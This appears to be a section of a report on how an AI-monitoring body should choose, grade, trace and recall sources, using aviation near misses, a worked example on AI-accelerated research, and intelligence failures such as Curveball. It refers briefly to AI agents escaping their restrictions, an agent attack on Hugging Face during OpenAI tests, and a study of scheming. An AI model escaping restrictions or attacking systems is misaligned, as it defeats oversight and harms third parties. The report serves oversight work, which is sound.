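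### Do incidents come too late?

Critics can reasonably object that incident reports are a poor way to foresee a catastrophe, because they record it only after it has happened. A model capable of causing a catastrophe might also behave well until it was likely to succeed, leaving no smaller failures to learn from.

The objection is weaker for dangers that tend to produce near misses first. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential system, run by NASA, for pilots and others to report such events.

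How much warning near misses give depends on how often an event of that type turns into a catastrophe and how often monitors hear about it when it doesn't. Let p be the chance that one event is catastrophic, and d the chance that the body hears about an event that isn't. If the events are independent, the chance that it hears of at least one near miss before the first catastrophe is

d(1 − p) / (d(1 − p) + p)

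If one event in 100 is catastrophic and the body hears of 10% of the near misses, it has a 91% chance of a warning before the first catastrophe. If one in 10 is catastrophic, the chance falls to 47%, though hearing of half the near misses would raise that to 82%. None of these figures is an estimate for AI, and the share of events that are catastrophic might well increase as models become more capable. In that case, a long series of harmless escapes by weak models would be little evidence that an escape by a much stronger one would be harmless.

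Warnings are also useful only if people change what they do in response. OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, and responded to the most serious by shutting down one system and then resuming its tests two days later. METR has since urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, including why the agents acted as they did. A company that follows this advice will probably report more incidents than a less careful competitor, so a monitoring body that ranked companies by their incident counts would penalise those that searched most thoroughly for incidents.

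## How should a monitoring body choose and weigh its sources?

No monitoring body can consult every source, and the right ones depend on the question. Incident logs can show how AI agents escape their restrictions, but they reveal almost nothing about how fast a company's research is moving. It therefore makes sense to start with a question and work back to the sources:

1. State the question and the decision that depends on it.
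2. List what someone would observe if the answer were yes, and what they would observe if it were no.
3. Work out which sources could detect each sign.
4. Mark the signs that the body's current sources would miss.
5. Spend on the gap that is most likely to change the decision.

This works only for dangers someone has already thought of, so a monitoring body should keep part of its budget for searching more widely, without a fixed question.

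### A worked example

A monitoring body may need to know whether AI is now speeding up a company's own AI research, because if it is, dangerous abilities could arrive before regulators are ready for them.

A monitoring body should word its question carefully so that it doesn't assume something unproven. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a training guide for American military analysts, calls "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" a badly stated question because it assumes that the weapons exist. "How much is AI accelerating this company?" has the same fault, because it assumes that AI is accelerating the company. A better version is "Is this company improving its models at least twice as fast as it would without AI's help?" The answer might inform a decision about whether a government should require reports on unreleased models every month instead of every three months.

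Many obvious signs that AI is speeding up research are nearly useless because they would appear even if it weren't. For example, engineers might use AI to write most of their code even if a shortage of computing power still held back their research. It would be more informative to know how much research slows when the AI tools break down for a day. If AI is doing much of the work, the slowdown should be noticeable, and results should also improve faster than growth in staff and computing power would explain.

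| Source type | What it could show | Delay | Who controls it | What its silence means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company publications | The company's own estimate of the speed-up | Weeks to months | The company, within the limits of disclosure laws | Little, unless the company is known to have measured the speed-up |
| Benchmarks | Whether models are improving faster, but not why | Months, if the best models are unreleased | Test designers, and the company through its release dates | Weak evidence against a speed-up, since the gains may be in unreleased models |
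| Public discussion | Staff members' impressions, and rumours to follow up | Days to months | Nobody in particular, though companies start many of the stories | Almost nothing, because most staff have to keep research confidential |
| Insiders | How much research AI does, and what happens when it is unavailable | Days to months | Employees, and the company through access and redactions | Little if staff are afraid to talk; much more if assessors had full access and could publish |
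| Procurement and infrastructure records | Whether extra computing power could explain faster progress | Often none, since building starts long before training | Suppliers, utilities and local officials | Extra computing power is a less likely explanation, unless the company rents it |
| Incident reports | What AI agents were doing in the company's research when something went wrong | Days to over a year | The company, victims and regulators | Almost nothing, because research can speed up without an incident |

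The main gap in outside evidence is why progress has sped up. Benchmarks can show that it has, and infrastructure records can help test one rival explanation, but someone has to look inside the company to learn how much of the speedup comes from AI. METR, which estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, found most of its best evidence inside the company.

Whether to pay for that evidence depends on what decisions it could change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the body puts the probability of a twofold speed-up at 60%. The government will introduce monthly reports if that estimate reaches 80% and drop the idea if it falls to 30%. A new benchmark tracker would show a jump 60% of the time if the speed-up is real and 40% of the time if it is not. The body's estimate would rise to 69% if the tracker showed a jump and fall to 50% if it didn't, so neither result would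 change what the government does.

A review of the company's experiment logs would find the expected pattern 80% of the time if the answer is yes and 20% of the time if it is no. The estimate would rise to 86% if the review found the pattern and fall to 27% if it didn't, so either result would settle the matter. The review could be worth buying even if it cost ten times as much as the tracker.

If the company refuses to share its logs, the body could ask for something narrower, such as how much research slowed during the last few outages. If the company refuses that too, the body should say in its assessment that this information is missing and keep its estimate uncertain.

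### Grading sources and reports

The body has to decide how far to trust each report it receives. NATO armies have long given each report two grades. A letter rates the source, from A for "completely reliable" to E for "unreliable", and a number rates the content, from 1 for "confirmed by other sources" to 5 for "improbable". F and 6 mean the grader cannot judge. A report graded C2 comes from a fairly reliable source and is probably true.

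The source and the information get separate grades because good sources sometimes pass on bad information. An excellent source may repeat something it admits is third- or fourth-hand, and a source with a poor record occasionally has critical information. The Defense Intelligence Agency therefore tells analysts to finish judging the information before they consider who supplied it.

Most insiders at AI companies will probably talk to a monitoring body only once, so they should start with an F, which means their reliability can't be judged, not that it is low. A report from an unknown contractor may still deserve a 2 (probably true) if it includes a log that others can check. The letter can also depend on the subject, since a company might be fairly reliable about its models' abilities but less reliable about its own safeguards.

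In practice, people find it hard to grade a source's reliability separately from the accuracy of its information. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes an earlier army field exercise in which fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of the grades given, 87% were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and B2 alone made up 74%. Some matching is reasonable, because reliable sources tend to provide true information. But a grade given to about three quarters of the graded reports doesn't help anyone choose between those reports.

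Samet then tested 37 army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. Their estimates of the chance that a "possibly true" report was true ranged from 40% to 80%. For a report from a "not usually reliable" source, the estimates ranged from about 15% to 70%. Individual captains were fairly consistent when they repeated the tasks two weeks later, so the spread came mostly from differences in how they understood the words. Twenty-four of the captains said they could not truly judge source and content independently.

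The study is small and old, 16 of the captains had never used the grades before the course, and the captains judged bare codes instead of real reports. Still, a monitoring body that writes "fairly reliable" in a memo should expect its readers to interpret the phrase very differently. Samet suggested giving a single number for how likely the report is to be true, based on everything known about it, including the source's record.

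A likelihood ratio would arguably be better than a probability, which already includes what the grader believed beforehand. A reader who combines that probability with the same background evidence will count the evidence twice. The body could keep both checks in its files, have three or more people grade important reports independently, and give readers the average and range of their grades.

The top grade for content, a 1, can be misleading. Samet asked what should happen when a few sources confirm one another by reporting the same highly improbable thing. The 15 articles that the OECD's monitor collected about one British study of scheming could easily earn a 1, although none of them independently confirmed the study.

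### Tracing and recalling reports

A monitoring body needs to trace every report to its origin. For each claim, it could record who first made it, how that person knew, when they learned it, and which of the body's own judgements rely on it.

The last item is easy to neglect, because someone can know that a source is doubtful without realising how much depends on it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, James Pavitt, the CIA's deputy director for operations, knew there were problems with the handling of Curveball, whose fabrications supported the American claims about mobile weapons laboratories. But Pavitt did not know that Curveball was the main source for the assessments of biological weapons.

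Warnings also need to be written down. One officer described telephoning CIA director George Tenet at about midnight before Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations and warning him not to rely on Curveball. Tenet later told investigators that he did not recall such a warning.

When a report turns out to be false, the body should recall it by telling everyone who received it and revising any work based on it. *Quality of Information Check*, a summary of a CIA technique, recommends flagging recalled reports and reviewing the analysis that used them. It also recommends re-examining information that analysts had dismissed, since circumstances may have changed.

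Recalling a report is embarrassing, so people put it off. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) describes how a CIA analyst in Iraq reported serious doubts about Curveball in the summer and autumn of 2003. Late that year the agency still did not want to admit that Curveball was a fabricator, partly because of how this would look to its own leaders. A monitoring body could give someone who had no part in using a report the power to recall it.

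In AI, a recall will more often be due to a faulty measurement than to a lie. When OpenAI found that many SWE-bench Verified problems had broken tests, any body that had used those scores as evidence of a slowdown should have reopened that judgement, which would take minutes with a good register.

Losing a piece of evidence does not by itself make the claim false. If a report with a likelihood ratio of 3 raised a claim's probability from 10% to 25%, withdrawing the report should return the probability to 10%, not zero.

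### Checking a scan afterwards

Few groups have tested whether their scans worked. Conservation scientists did so in *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019), which revisited the 15 topics from their own 2009 scan. They reviewed what had happened to each topic, counted its mentions in scientific papers and the news, and scored how much its importance had changed. According to Wintle and colleagues' summary, five topics had clearly grown, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had developed moderately, one had had little effect and three had not emerged.

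The successes were not obvious at the time. In a 2010 survey of 12 conservation organisations, 77% of respondents had not heard of microplastics as an issue. However, the scientists were evaluating their own work, and article counts measure attention as well as importance.

The review also did not cover important topics that the scan had missed, so the share of important topics the scan caught is unknown. The five topics that grew would be half of the total if the scan missed five others of equal importance, but a tenth if it missed 45.

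A monitoring body could record what its AI scan missed if it planned for this from the start. Each year, people who had no part in the scan would list the most important developments in frontier AI, using sources the scan did not use. Staff would then search the scan's dated files for each development and note the last stage of the scan it reached, if any.

| Where the trail ended | What to look at |
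|---|---|
| Nobody knew in advance | Probably nothing, though better general preparation might help |
| A source that the body did not use, or could not reach | Choice of sources and legal access |
| A source that the body used, but its search did not pick up the item | Search terms and software |
| The body's files, because staff rejected the item | How staff judge and rank items |
| The body's published report, because nobody acted on it | How the body delivers warnings, and who has to respond |

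This would let a monitoring body count how often collection, analysis or response is to blame, which is now disputed in general terms. For most monitors, the attack on Hugging Face would go in the second row, because the specific warnings were inside OpenAI.

A monitoring body needs to keep the items that its staff reject. Wintle and colleagues cite a scan of Antarctic science as a good example. The scan cut roughly 1,000 proposed questions to 80, but the organisers put all the proposed questions in a public database, so anyone can check whether a rejected question later became important.

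Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020), in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, recommend asking after a surprise who was surprised, in what way and when. An analyst may have expected an event that shocked a minister, or expected the event but not its timing. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, adds that warnings succeed or fail by degree, and judges separately how accurate and timely the analysis was, how well it was communicated within the organisation, and how decision-makers responded. A warning that led a company to limit an attack without preventing it would count as a partial success.

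Ten years is too long to wait in a field that changes this quickly. Checks after six months and two years would be more useful, as long as the body does not dismiss a warning just because nothing has happened yet. It should also review its false alarms, because otherwise it could reduce its misses simply by warning about everything.

### The costs of wider collection

One drawback of adding sources is more false alarms. Suppose ten of 1,000 leads concern real dangers, and a new source flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It produces nine true alarms and 99 false ones, so only about one alarm in 12 is real. If the body waits for a second, equally accurate and independent source to flag the same lead, about eight true alarms and ten false ones remain, but it misses about one more real danger. The body might therefore run a low-effort private check after a single alarm and require more evidence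 before warning the public.

Wider collection can also invade people's privacy. Research logs may contain employees' private messages, and a file of insiders' names would attract hackers and a company looking for a leaker. The body should collect team totals instead of records on individuals when the totals would answer its question. It still has to be able to trace a report to its origin, so it could store names separately and let only a few people connect them to reports.

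Trade secrets raise a similar problem. An assessor can find out whether an outage slowed a company's research without taking away details of what the researchers were trying to discover. Companies accept narrow requests more readily, and the answers do less damage if they leak. But narrow requests also make it easier for a company to leave out context, so there is a case for letting the assessor see more than they can copy or publish.

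If an institute quietly recruits a company's employees as sources, the company may feel ambushed and end the institute's voluntary access to unreleased models. That loss might well outweigh what the employees could tell it. It may be better for a separate organisation to receive insiders' reports, as NASA does with reports from American pilots.

Companies will also adapt to what monitors watch. If regulators treated slower research during outages as the sign of acceleration, a company that wanted to avoid new rules might stop recording outages. Monitors can make this harder by combining several measures, favouring signs that are expensive to fake, such as large building projects, and keeping some checks private.

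### When better use of existing evidence would help more

A more basic objection is that analysts mostly need to think better about the information they already have. In *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Richards Heuer questioned the assumption that lack of information is the main obstacle to accurate judgement. His best-known evidence is an experiment in which experts predicted the results of horse races. ASPI, an Australian think tank, reports that with a small amount of data the experts were right 15% to 20% of the time and estimated their own accuracy roughly correctly. More data made them steadily more confident but no more accurate.

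This is a good reason not to buy a seventh benchmark tracker. It is weaker evidence against adding a new kind of source, because the experts received only more data of the same kind about each horse's past performance, and no new kind of information, such as a private conversation with the stable vet.

In some cases, combining existing information might have been enough to give warning. Wintle and colleagues suggest that combining air traffic data with disease surveillance might have helped people anticipate the arrival of West Nile virus in the United States in 1999. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) point out in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* that analysts can leave out relevant data, often because they don't know the source exists. A shared catalogue of sources might fix this much more cheaply than collecting new data.

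Sometimes neither approach will work. Ikani and colleagues quote the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, who called the Arab uprisings of 2010 and 2011 unpredictable because the organisations that held the secrets "had no clue it was going to happen". More access to those organisations would not have helped anyone predict the uprisings.

Money is better spent on analysis than on a new source when the deciding fact is already in someone's files, as the dimensions of Iraq's rockets were, or when the new source would mostly repeat the old ones. A quick test is to have analysts write down what they would conclude from each result the new source might produce. If the conclusion is always the same, the money would be better spent on analysis, or on finding out why none of those results would change their minds.

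Reading existing sources more carefully is not enough when they would look much the same whether or not the danger was real. For example, a more careful reading of Anthropic's public scores could not have settled whether its progress had sped up permanently or jumped once.
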